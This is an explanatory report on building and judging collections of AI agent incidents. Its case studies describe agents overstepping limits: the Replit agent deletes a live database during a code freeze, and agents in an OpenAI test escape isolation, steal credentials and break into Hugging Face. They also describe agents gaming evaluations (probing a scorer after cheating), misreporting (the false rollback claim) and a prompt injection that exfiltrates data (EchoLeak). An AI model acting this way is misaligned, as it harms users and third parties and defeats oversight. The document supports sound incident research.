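# Collecting AI agent incidents from public sources, and judging how reliable they are

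## How an AI agent failure becomes public

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps. These tools can include a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). Agents write software, search company files and answer customers, and some of their failures cause people to lose data, money or privacy. No complete public register of these failures exists, so anyone studying them has to rely on what companies, security researchers, journalists and users choose to publish.

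In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, an online coding platform. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his entire live database of real business data during a code freeze, when he had forbidden all changes. SaaStr later reported that the agent had deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and had failed to follow eleven warnings in capital letters.

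The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. He posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Two parties with their own access to the facts have therefore confirmed the deletion, but only SaaStr has vouched for the number of records.

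A month earlier, researchers at the startup Aim Security had published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out a user's private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said that it had harmed no customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

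### Harm that happened and harm that someone showed to be possible

Press and researchers sometimes call both the Replit deletion and EchoLeak incidents, but only the Replit deletion was one in the sense used here. An incident is an event in which an AI agent's action, or an attack on the agent, harmed someone or crossed a limit that someone had set for the agent. The Replit deletion did both. Each collection has its own rule for exactly which events count. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when a permission check stops an agent's delete command. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers that an attack works, without a real victim. EchoLeak was a vulnerability, and the attack that Aim's researchers built was the proof of concept for it.

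Realized harm is harm that a real party suffered, not harm that a demonstration showed to be possible. Lemkin's case counts even though he recovered the data, because his live database was gone for a time and he had to restore it against the agent's advice. But the harm was smaller than the headlines suggest. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of AI failures, lists the case as incident 1152 under a title that ends with "Loss of Production Data". That title was accurate on 18 July, but someone who reads only the title today will think the data was never recovered.

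*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that drafts common standards for its member countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses count as hazards, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Under these definitions, the Replit deletion is an incident and EchoLeak is a hazard.

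Agent failures are hard to classify when the agent crosses a limit but harms nobody. On 20 July Lemkin posted that Replit's agent had broken a code freeze again, and The Register's account mentions no damage from it. Under the OECD's definitions, that is a hazard at most. Under a rule that includes crossed limits, it is an incident, so two careful collections could classify it differently without either being wrong.

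It is important to separate agent failures that caused harm from flaws that were disclosed before they could. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. (Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.) The registry includes both Replit and EchoLeak but codes only Replit as realized harm. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) has "real-world" in its title because the flaw was in a product on sale, but the paper describes a disclosure that prevented harm.

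Across the whole catalog, 184 records involve realized harm, and they are very unevenly spread:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most of the 487 records describe the work of security researchers, so it would be misleading to count them all as failures in use. There are a few exceptions, because a demonstration can itself do damage. In one record from 2026, a research test ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented, which Kumar and colleagues classify as realized harm.

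### Why an agent's failure is hard to document

A user can capture most of the evidence of a chatbot's wrong answer by copying the question and the answer, but an agent's failure can't be recorded so compactly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents, describes an agent's failure as a trajectory: a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and changes in the systems around the agent. The decisive step may happen long before any damage is visible.

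To reconstruct the Replit deletion, an investigator would want the commands in order, the results of the database queries just before it, the agent's permissions, and evidence of whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's context (the text available to the model) at the time. Lemkin published screenshots of messages, including the agent's explanation that it "panicked" at empty query results, which the press repeated widely. This explanation is weak evidence because the agent generated it when Lemkin questioned it after the deletion, and other text it generated was wrong about the rollback.

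*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly). SaaStr's account includes possible causes of all three kinds. Replit used one database for development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it and apparently misread the empty results. Working out how much each cause contributed would require activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, which developers and deployers hold. Ezell and colleagues note that public reports usually leave out the sensitive parts of this information, such as browser history or the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through its next steps).

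Permissions can be hard to trace because an agent may act with its user's identity or its own, and may hand work to a second agent. Pustozerova and colleagues want a report to state which identity was used for each tool call. An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory that takes effect much later. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a slow compromise can last longer. Some of the context may be lost as soon as the run ends, and a compromised agent may alter the logs. In some failures, every component works as its makers intended and the fault lies in how they interact, so no single log records it.

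### From the event to the public record

Someone has to notice an incident before it can reach a collection, so quiet leaks and small errors are the first to be missed. Lemkin's incident was easy to notice because he came back to his project and found the database gone. Data theft through a flaw like EchoLeak would have been much harder to spot. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Copilot hid the source of the instructions, so the user could not trace what had happened. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of posts on X for AI systems that covertly work against their users, adds that less technical users may not recognize odd behavior as worth reporting.

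The person who notices must then connect the damage to an agent. If the agent worked under its user's account, its commands can look like the user's own, and a deleted file can be mistaken for the result of human error or an ordinary software bug. Even when there is a public report, the agent's role can remain unclear. Kumar and colleagues separate cases in which the agent acted from those in which it was the target or a person acted on its output, and they mark this classification as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. That figure excludes events that nobody traced to an agent.

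Someone must then decide to make the failure public, and failures inside companies are probably the ones most often lost at this step. Lemkin was a founder with an online following, writing about his own project. A professional developer who sees the same thing at work often cannot share the transcript, because it contains an employer's confidential material. Legal duties to report add little to the public record, because an incident can be reported as the law requires without researchers ever seeing it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities that have no mandate to share them publicly. California's law on frontier AI, like New York's from 2027, covers only a handful of developers and does not require public disclosure.

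Finally, someone has to publish the account where others will find it. Many collections rely on the press for this, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, warns that they therefore overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues add that sudden, dramatic events are more likely to be covered than slow, diffuse ones. Coverage also changes over time, because growing public attention to AI produces more reports, while failures that have become routine attract less coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, describes both effects and suggests that underreporting probably far outweighs the increase from public attention, but it does not measure either effect.

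Collections typically record the date a report appeared, which according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) can be days or months after the event. This disclosure delay was short for the Replit deletion because the victim posted at once. Aim found EchoLeak in January 2025 and published it in June, so a chart by publication date would place the discovery five months late.

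### Five kinds of source

Failures that get through these steps are recorded in five kinds of document: first-party disclosures, security advisories, CVE records, press reports and community reports. A first-party disclosure is a public account by an organization involved in the event. A security advisory is a notice, usually from a product's maker, that describes a vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. This category also includes researchers' own reports on the flaws they find. A CVE record is an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each vulnerability one identifier. A community report is an account by a user in a forum, on social media or in a project's issue tracker, the page where users and developers log faults.

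| Kind of source | Who writes it | From what knowledge | With what motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party disclosure | Developer, operator, evaluator or victim | Own logs and staff; a victim knows the damage but seldom the cause | Reassure customers, meet a duty, warn others, press for a remedy |
| Security advisory or researcher's report | The product's maker, or whoever found the flaw | Tests of the product; rarely any knowledge of real victims | Get users to install the fix; for researchers, credit and sometimes clients |
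| CVE record | An organization with authority to assign identifiers, often the maker | What the finder and the maker supply | Give defenders one name for one flaw |
| Press report | A journalist | Interviews, documents, and often other people's posts | Inform readers and attract them |
| Community report | A user | What appeared on the user's own screen | Get help, complain, warn, gain attention |

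These kinds of source can overlap. Lemkin's posts on X about the Replit deletion resemble a community report, but they are also a victim's disclosure, because he ran the organization that lost the data. The Register and Fortune based their articles on those posts, so the articles confirm that he made the claims but provide much less evidence that the claims are true. EchoLeak appeared in a researchers' report, a press article and a CVE record. Someone who searched only CVE records could find EchoLeak but would be unlikely to find the Replit deletion, because it involved no attacker.

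People's motives for publishing affect which events get reported, but a motive does not make an account false. Aim Security, for example, had reason to stress the danger of the flaw it found, because it offers its clients protection against such flaws. Microsoft had reason to play the danger down and still confirmed the flaw.

For that reason, none of the five kinds can show how often agents fail, only what somebody disclosed. A rising count can mean that people report more readily, that they use more agents, or that each use has become more harmful, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the raw number mixes all three. One very active publisher can also shift the figures. Kumar and colleagues' catalog includes 336 records of generative systems whose agent acted, and a single independent security-research site supplied 75 of them, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the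 share with realized harm from 24 to 31 percent. Successful safeguards also distort the count, because people seldom publish reports about controls that worked.

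## Deciding what to count, and what existing databases count

A collection's total depends above all on its inclusion rule, the written test that an event must pass to get a record. AIR, the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, has 487 records. Removing 44 on self-driving vehicles, robots and similar machines, and two that do not involve AI, leaves 441. The agent itself acted in 336 of these, and someone was actually harmed in 81 of those 336. Each of the four totals is a fair count of the AI agent incidents in AIR, so a total means little without its inclusion rule.

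The gap between collections is much wider. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specializes in AI, keeps a ledger of agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend, which excludes deliberate misuse. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger had 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which covers AI of every kind, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from roughly 14,783 in May.

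Other collections fall between these two. The open dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (Guilherme Jr, 2026) includes flaws and demonstrations as well as attacks, and had 7,725 entries in June. PointGuard AI (2026), a security vendor, counted nearly 80 incidents in February. The Orca AI Incident Archive had 354 records in September, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). Seventy of those are policy items, so excluding only policy items would cut the archive by about a fifth.

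| Collection | What qualifies | What one record stands for | Who checks | Size and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's ledger (IT Brew) | Harmful agent actions that the operator did not intend | A publicly reported incident | Manifold | 59, October 2026 |
| PointGuard AI's tracker | Documented AI security incidents and demonstrated vulnerabilities | An incident or a flaw | PointGuard's lab, with outside practitioners | Nearly 80, February 2026 |
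| Orca archive (Mynavi News) | Agent security events, research, flaws, threat reports, policy | Any of these | Its publisher, FlashLabs | 354, September 2026 |
| AIR (Kumar and colleagues) | Agent-related events, flaws and tests with a source and a quotation | An event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a flaw | One curator, then a second reviewer | 487, September 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from AI of every kind | An incident, linked to the reports about it | Human editors | Numbering had reached 1,152 with the Replit case of July 2025 |
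| Guilherme Jr's dataset | Attacks, disclosed flaws, demonstrations, red-team findings | An event, a flaw or a type of attack | Scripts; people for some entries | 7,725, June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards of every kind in the news | A cluster of news articles | Software | About 19,565, December 2026 |

Four more collections come up often. AIAAIC is a repository of incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation, collected by human curators. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. ATLAS, which the US research organization MITRE maintains, organizes attack techniques and illustrates them with case studies. AVID is a database of AI vulnerabilities. ATLAS and AVID are useful for learning how an attack works, but neither is a list of agent failures.

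### How material gets in, and the errors that follow

The OECD's monitor is automated. Its news comes from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard or something else, such as background to an earlier case. It also generates a summary and a short reason for the label, and the site displays both.

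These reasons make the monitor's mistakes easy to find. Of the first 17 entries on the OECD's list at the start of December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings from a public figure or an authority. One was Elon Musk's statement in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, which the software tagged with the harm type "Physical (death)". The few entries that might involve an agent were attacks by people using AI tools, and none of the 17 described an agent that failed its own user.

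The May 2026 list has other kinds of error. It includes a planned trial of self-driving buses in Japan as a hazard. It counts an entry on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and other models as an incident, although the stated reason includes the words "no specific incident of harm is detailed". In another entry, a researcher took control of robot lawnmowers and nearly ran over a journalist, but the software tagged it with physical injury. Allegations can also count as incidents. In December, a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI counted as one on the day it made the news, before any court had ruled.

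The OECD now describes the monitor as a "media discourse monitor", which fairly describes what it measures. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the data that way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage over time. For agent failures, the monitor is most useful as a source of leads. Finding leads has become harder, because the December entries no longer give each system's level of autonomy, as the May entries did.

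Guilherme Jr's dataset relies on scripts that download other collections and search vulnerability databases for 56 keywords. An entry must have a working link and describe a real exploitation, breach or misuse, a disclosed vulnerability, a demonstrated attack or a reproducible red-team finding (the result of a deliberate attempt to break a system). The scripts also create an entry for every probe in garak, Nvidia's scanner for testing language models. A probe is a stored test for one kind of attack. It has no victim or incident date, so some of the dataset's 7,725 "incidents" are not events. When the scripts merge two entries, they keep the higher severity, which pushes ratings upward. Each entry has a quality label (curated, reviewed or auto), and anyone using the dataset should filter by it before counting.

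AIFI, a commercial dataset whose site advertises daily updates, had more than 5,950 "documented AI failure cases" in May 2026. Its front page had no explanation of how cases get in or who checks them. Among the first cases, marked REAL and CRITICAL, was a flaw in nginx-ui, a tool for managing web servers through a browser. The CVE Program's *Nginx UI* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication, a common fault in web software. The security company Rapid7 explains that an attacker could reach the tool's server for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to tools and data) without logging in, and from there control the web servers. An attacker can do this without using AI and without any AI system making a mistake.

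The flaw was serious, and according to AIFI's entry, attackers were already using it. It might also qualify under AIR's rule, which covers interfaces built for agents, but AIR would have to code it as a weakness in an AI component rather than as an agent's action. So AIFI's error is more in the label than in the decision to list the flaw. AIFI gives the same label to a bug report about a coding tool that returned an error when a conversation grew too long. It also rates 84 percent of its cases as high or critical, so the rating does little to distinguish nuisances from disasters.

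Human curators avoid such mistakes, but they read fewer sources and their habits shape the result. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and for some events outside English-speaking countries they relied on English summaries in the AI Incident Database. One person assigned or settled AIR's first labels. A second person then checked all 487 records while seeing those labels, so nobody knows how often two people labeling separately would have agreed.

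AIR also accepts submissions from the public, which need a link to a source, a sentence on what the agent did and a reply address. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, calls AIR a "verified registry", but according to the paper, the check establishes that a source made a claim, and the claim can still be wrong in its details.

### Collections that copy from each other, and owners with something to sell

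When two collections list the same event, they have often taken it from the same source. The MIT tracker relabels incidents from the AI Incident Database, so a match between the two doesn't confirm an incident. PointGuard AI lists the AI Incident Database, MIT's AI risk project and the NVD (the US National Vulnerability Database, which republishes CVE records) among its sources. AIR's curator searched existing incident databases along with advisories, court records and the press. Guilherme Jr's dataset draws on the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor, AIAAIC, MIT's data, ATLAS, AVID and the NVD. An event could therefore appear in four of these collections on the basis of a single newspaper article.

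Collections also share original sources. Embrace The Red, the security-research site that supplied 75 of AIR's 336 core records, is also on Guilherme Jr's list of sources. If both collections contain many prompt injections (attacks that hide instructions in text an AI system reads), that may be partly because one researcher likes to study them.

This overlap has already affected published research. Pustozerova and colleagues plot the OECD monitor's total next to the agent incidents in Guilherme Jr's dataset, and conclude from the chart that a large fraction of all AI incidents involve language models and agents. The two counts can't be used to work out that fraction, because the monitor counts clusters of news, while the dataset also counts flaws and demonstrations, many of which never made the news. The dataset also includes entries from the monitor.

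Several database owners sell protection against the failures they count. Manifold and PointGuard are security companies, and Kumar and colleagues' employer sells security products for agents. The Orca archive is part of the website of OrcaRouter, a gateway that companies use to send requests to AI models. AIFI sells its data. The OECD has no product to sell, and Guilherme Jr gives his dataset away. A commercial owner may well keep an honest list, but it has a reason to prefer a broad counting rule and a high total, so its figures need the same checks as other marketing. For example, PointGuard's announcement placed more than half of its incidents in "the first 90 days of 2026", but it was published on 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

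Ownership also affects what others may do with the data. The Orca archive and Guilherme Jr's dataset are licensed for reuse with attribution. Enkrypt AI reserves all rights in AIR for now and asks people to get in touch before they reuse it.

### AIR's coding scheme

Of the collections compared here, AIR has the most carefully documented rule for what to include, and its structure is a reasonable model for a new collection. To qualify, an event, flaw or test must involve a mechanism specific to agents, such as tool use, delegated authority or retrieval of outside documents. The rule excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of bias in a model's output, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that produce only text and no concrete security failure.

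Every record also needs at least one source that the curator has retrieved, with a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or the flaw. Kumar and colleagues prefer the vendor, the researcher, a court or a regulator as the source. If they cannot retrieve the original, they accept a secondary report and lower the record's confidence to medium, which they did for 30 of the 487 records. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source. They keep these in a quarantine file and exclude them from all statistics.

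The curator then codes each record by answering separate questions:

| Question | Permitted answers | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| How did it become public? | In the wild; safety failure; responsible disclosure; research demonstration | "Safety failure" requires that no adversary supplied the trigger |
| What part did the AI play? | The agent acted; the AI was the target; a person acted on its output; the source only elicited a response | An agent that fetches something without a human choice in between has acted |
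| Did a real party suffer a consequence? | Yes; no | An attack on a live product stays "no" unless it affected a real party |
| How independently did the agent act? | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous | What the agent did in the event decides, whatever the product's advertising promises |

Keeping the questions separate prevents the common mistake of treating "real-world attack" as if it meant "harmful attack". An attack in the wild can fail, and a researcher's demonstration can hurt someone. The question about the AI's role matters just as much. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, and in 36 a person did the damage by acting on what the AI had produced. The remaining two only elicited a response. Someone studying what agents do when they go wrong needs the 380, while someone protecting an AI product from theft would start with the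 69.

The scheme still requires judgment. Kumar and colleagues list their basis for counting realized harm in five records of disclosures or demonstrations. In one, more than 30,000 people or systems downloaded a package during a research test, and companies used it in their code. A stricter curator could have answered "no", because it is debatable whether a download is a harm. Since the basis is listed, a reader who disagrees can change that answer and recount.

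### One event under two rules

AIR counts EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, as one record, AIR-2025-0039. Under AIR's rules the agent acted, because Copilot retrieved and displayed the material without anyone clicking on the malicious email. Kumar and colleagues rate its autonomy as "assistant" because a user had started the conversation with Copilot. They record no realized harm because nobody has documented harm to a customer, so readers who filter for harm will not see the record.

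Manifold's rule requires that an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend. EchoLeak has no documented victim, so a count of this kind would exclude it.

Unlike EchoLeak, the Replit deletion fits Manifold's rule exactly. In AIR it is a semi-autonomous agent's failure with realized harm. It is a doubtful case under Guilherme Jr's rule, because nobody exploited, breached or misused anything, and no researcher had reported a flaw. Of these two events, a strict collector of security events could therefore record only EchoLeak and a strict collector of harmful actions only Replit, so each would report one incident, but a different one.

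### Writing a rule of one's own

Collectors should settle the scope before they start searching, because anyone who has already found a dramatic case will be tempted to stretch the rule to fit it. They need to decide which systems count (only agents built on language models, or self-driving cars too) and which events count (realized harm, crossed limits, near misses, flaws, demonstrations). They also need to decide whether deliberate misuse by a person qualifies, and which period and languages the search covers. Yes-or-no questions work better than a paragraph of definition, since two people can answer them separately and compare their answers. Trying the questions on a dozen awkward cases, such as EchoLeak and the nginx-ui flaw, will show where the wording is imprecise. Collectors should keep a record of rejected cases and the reason for each rejection, so they can reconsider them if the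 rule changes.

Getting the counting unit right is harder than it looks. Enkrypt AI promises one record per event on its website, but in the paper a record can be an event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a single flaw. A malware campaign with thousands of victims then counts the same as one deleted folder. That is acceptable if the collection has a separate field for the number of victims and nobody mistakes the number of records for the number of people affected.

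Automated collections often have no fixed unit of counting. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* is a single entry about "multiple incidents" with agents such as OpenClaw, including data breaches, credit card theft and hijacked accounts. In a collection of events, this entry would have to become several records, each with its own source, or stay in quarantine until someone finds those sources.

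The unit a database counts should depend on its purpose. A security team deciding what to patch will want one record per flaw, while a regulator measuring how often customers lose money will want one per event.

Kumar and colleagues merge all reports of the same event into one record, and they keep a campaign as one record however many malicious files it involves. They record later attacks that exploit a flaw separately from the flaw itself only if the attacks have their own source and raise a separate question of whether harm occurred. For example, if criminals had exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it and a victim had come forward, the attack would have received a second record, linked to the first.

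Collectors also need a rule for counting repeated failures. Lemkin posted that Replit's agent broke a second code freeze two days after the deletion. If it did, a collector who counts crossed limits has to decide whether that was a new event or part of the first. The collector should record the decision and apply it to later cases in which a customer's agent fails twice.

Finally, every field needs "unknown" as a permitted value, distinct from "no", because public sources omit most of what a collector would like to know. In 390 of AIR's 487 records, the source doesn't reveal whether a safeguard held. Entering "no safeguard" in those cases would make it appear that agents mostly run unprotected, when nobody had described the protection. Kumar and colleagues also excluded fields that are nearly always empty from their analysis, including the size of financial losses.

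### Fields that only agents need

General incident forms cover the system, the harm and the people affected, but have nowhere to record an agent's individual steps. Ezell and colleagues ask for logs, system documentation and tool details, which would supply much of this missing information, but their framework is mainly for failures without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues deal with attacks and add memory, delegation and communication between agents, because an attacker can use any of these to get into a system or to hide.

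Their list has 17 elements. For the agent, they ask for the messages it exchanged with its user, the text of its reasoning, the origin of outside data, and everything it read or wrote. For its capabilities, they ask for the tools, the actions on the operating system, the identity and login tokens it used, the limits of trust between components, and the chain of people or agents that passed the task along. They also ask for the messages between agents, and the protocols that coordinated those agents, when several worked together.

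Autonomy, tools, and the arrangement of agents are each recorded twice, once for what the design allowed and once for what happened. The difference can explain a failure. Suppose an agent had permission to delete files but was supposed to ask first, and it deleted some without asking. A reader who knew only about the permission would suspect a careless setup, or a rogue agent if they knew only about the deletion. A reader who knew about both could see that the approval step failed.

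No public collection could fill in this list today. The privileges of the tools involved are unknown in all 487 of AIR's records, and Manifold found that companies' disclosures omit most details of an agent's setup. Some elements shouldn't be public anyway. A login token helps an investigator trace who did what, but anyone who finds a valid one in a public database can use it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate what an operator logs from what a report discloses, and for standardized reports they favor broad categories over narrative text. They leave open which elements should be mandatory.

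For a collection that draws on public sources, it is more realistic to require only a short set of fields: the source and its quotation, the dates of the event and of the report, AIR's four questions, the product, and the agent's actions in order, as far as anyone has described them. The rest of the list can be optional and default to "unknown". More of this information may become available if companies adopt common rules. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the framework would require participating companies to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of what went wrong.

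## Reading disclosures by developers, evaluators and victims

In most cases, companies still decide what to tell the public about an agent's failure, but their accounts are the only source for some facts. The organization that runs an agent has its logs and knows which model, settings and tools it was using and what staff had told it to do. A victim can see that someone broke into its database, but may be unable to tell that the intruder was another company's agent in the middle of a test.

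Organizations also have reasons to leave things out. Describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, details of how a company trains its models are trade secrets, and victims who sue can quote an admission. In the United States, experts' findings can also be kept confidential if the experts work in support of a company's lawyers, as the security company CrowdStrike and other outside experts did when OpenAI investigated its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face.

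### The Hugging Face intrusion, document by document

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, gave the first public account of the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July. Over a weekend, an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials (passwords and access keys). Hugging Face had reconstructed the intruder's path from a log of more than 17,000 events and informed the police.

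The company did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely available one with no restrictions, and it referred throughout to an "attacker". Both guesses were wrong, and no person had directed the attack. A collector using AIR's categories on 16 July would reasonably have filed the case as an attack in the wild, but a week later the correct category was safety failure.

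Hugging Face was more careful in describing the damage. It had "found no evidence" of tampering with the public models and datasets, had verified that its published software was clean, and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. These statements express different levels of certainty, which a summary such as "no customers affected" would obscure.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The models got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, then searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass. Nobody outside OpenAI could have established that this was a test or what the staff had intended.

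OpenAI called these findings preliminary and later added dated updates. The original post attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other online services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point.

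In its post of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate, but it could be misread to mean that OpenAI traced the intrusion by itself. The software developer Simon Willison later built a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and was told that they no longer worked. OpenAI's monitoring had detected strange behavior in its own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to connect that behavior to the intrusion.

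By then Hugging Face had also published a longer technical account. Fortune (2026) quoted one of its contributors, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI had contributed to the account and had given Hugging Face access to OpenAI's program for security teams. The longer account is more detailed than the notice of 16 July, but less independent of OpenAI.

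### What OpenAI's technical report changed

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Its biggest correction was to when the behavior began, which OpenAI now traced to May, when agents in training runs started leaving each other messages in an internal software service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through that service, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service failed on 4 July under the agents' activity. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff then repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

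Agents regained internet access the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July.

The report describes the damage in more detail than the victim's first notice did. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The report also describes a second intrusion, which the first post, on 21 July, left out. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers) inside OpenAI. According to the report's timeline, staff were already closing off that access on 20 July, the day before the post.

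Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings. OpenAI had little commercial reason to publicize them, so this part of the report is more credible than its reassurances, though not necessarily complete. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training or testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary from the same day, adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed or grasp its significance.

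A narrow statement can be true and still give the wrong impression. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report adds that a model from the same family as Astra, its next release, took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra and had different late-stage training. Both statements can be correct, but a reader of only the first might have concluded that the behavior had nothing to do with the next release.

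The strongest evidence in the series is a match between two companies' records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Each company could see part of the facts for itself, so the link does not depend on either one's word alone.

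### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behavior. They produced one joint report, also published on 26 August, which is sometimes mistaken for two separate reviews. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 are the agents that used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands in the same experiments, so the figures don't show that more than half of all the agents joined the attack.

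The review also changed the account of why the agents did it. OpenAI's first post described agents looking for the test's solutions, and its technical report still emphasizes this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's summary, which partly supports this conclusion, most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which it did not. The agents' actions are well documented, but their motive is a matter of interpretation, and two reports published on the same day differ on it.

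Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the limits of their work. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the training runs in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of its safeguards or the conduct of its investigation, so it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the alerts the company missed. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and OpenAI drew on their findings when writing it. Where the two reports agree, the reason may simply be that they used the same data.

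The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected that way can show how agents attacked, but not what share of them did. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set covering agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

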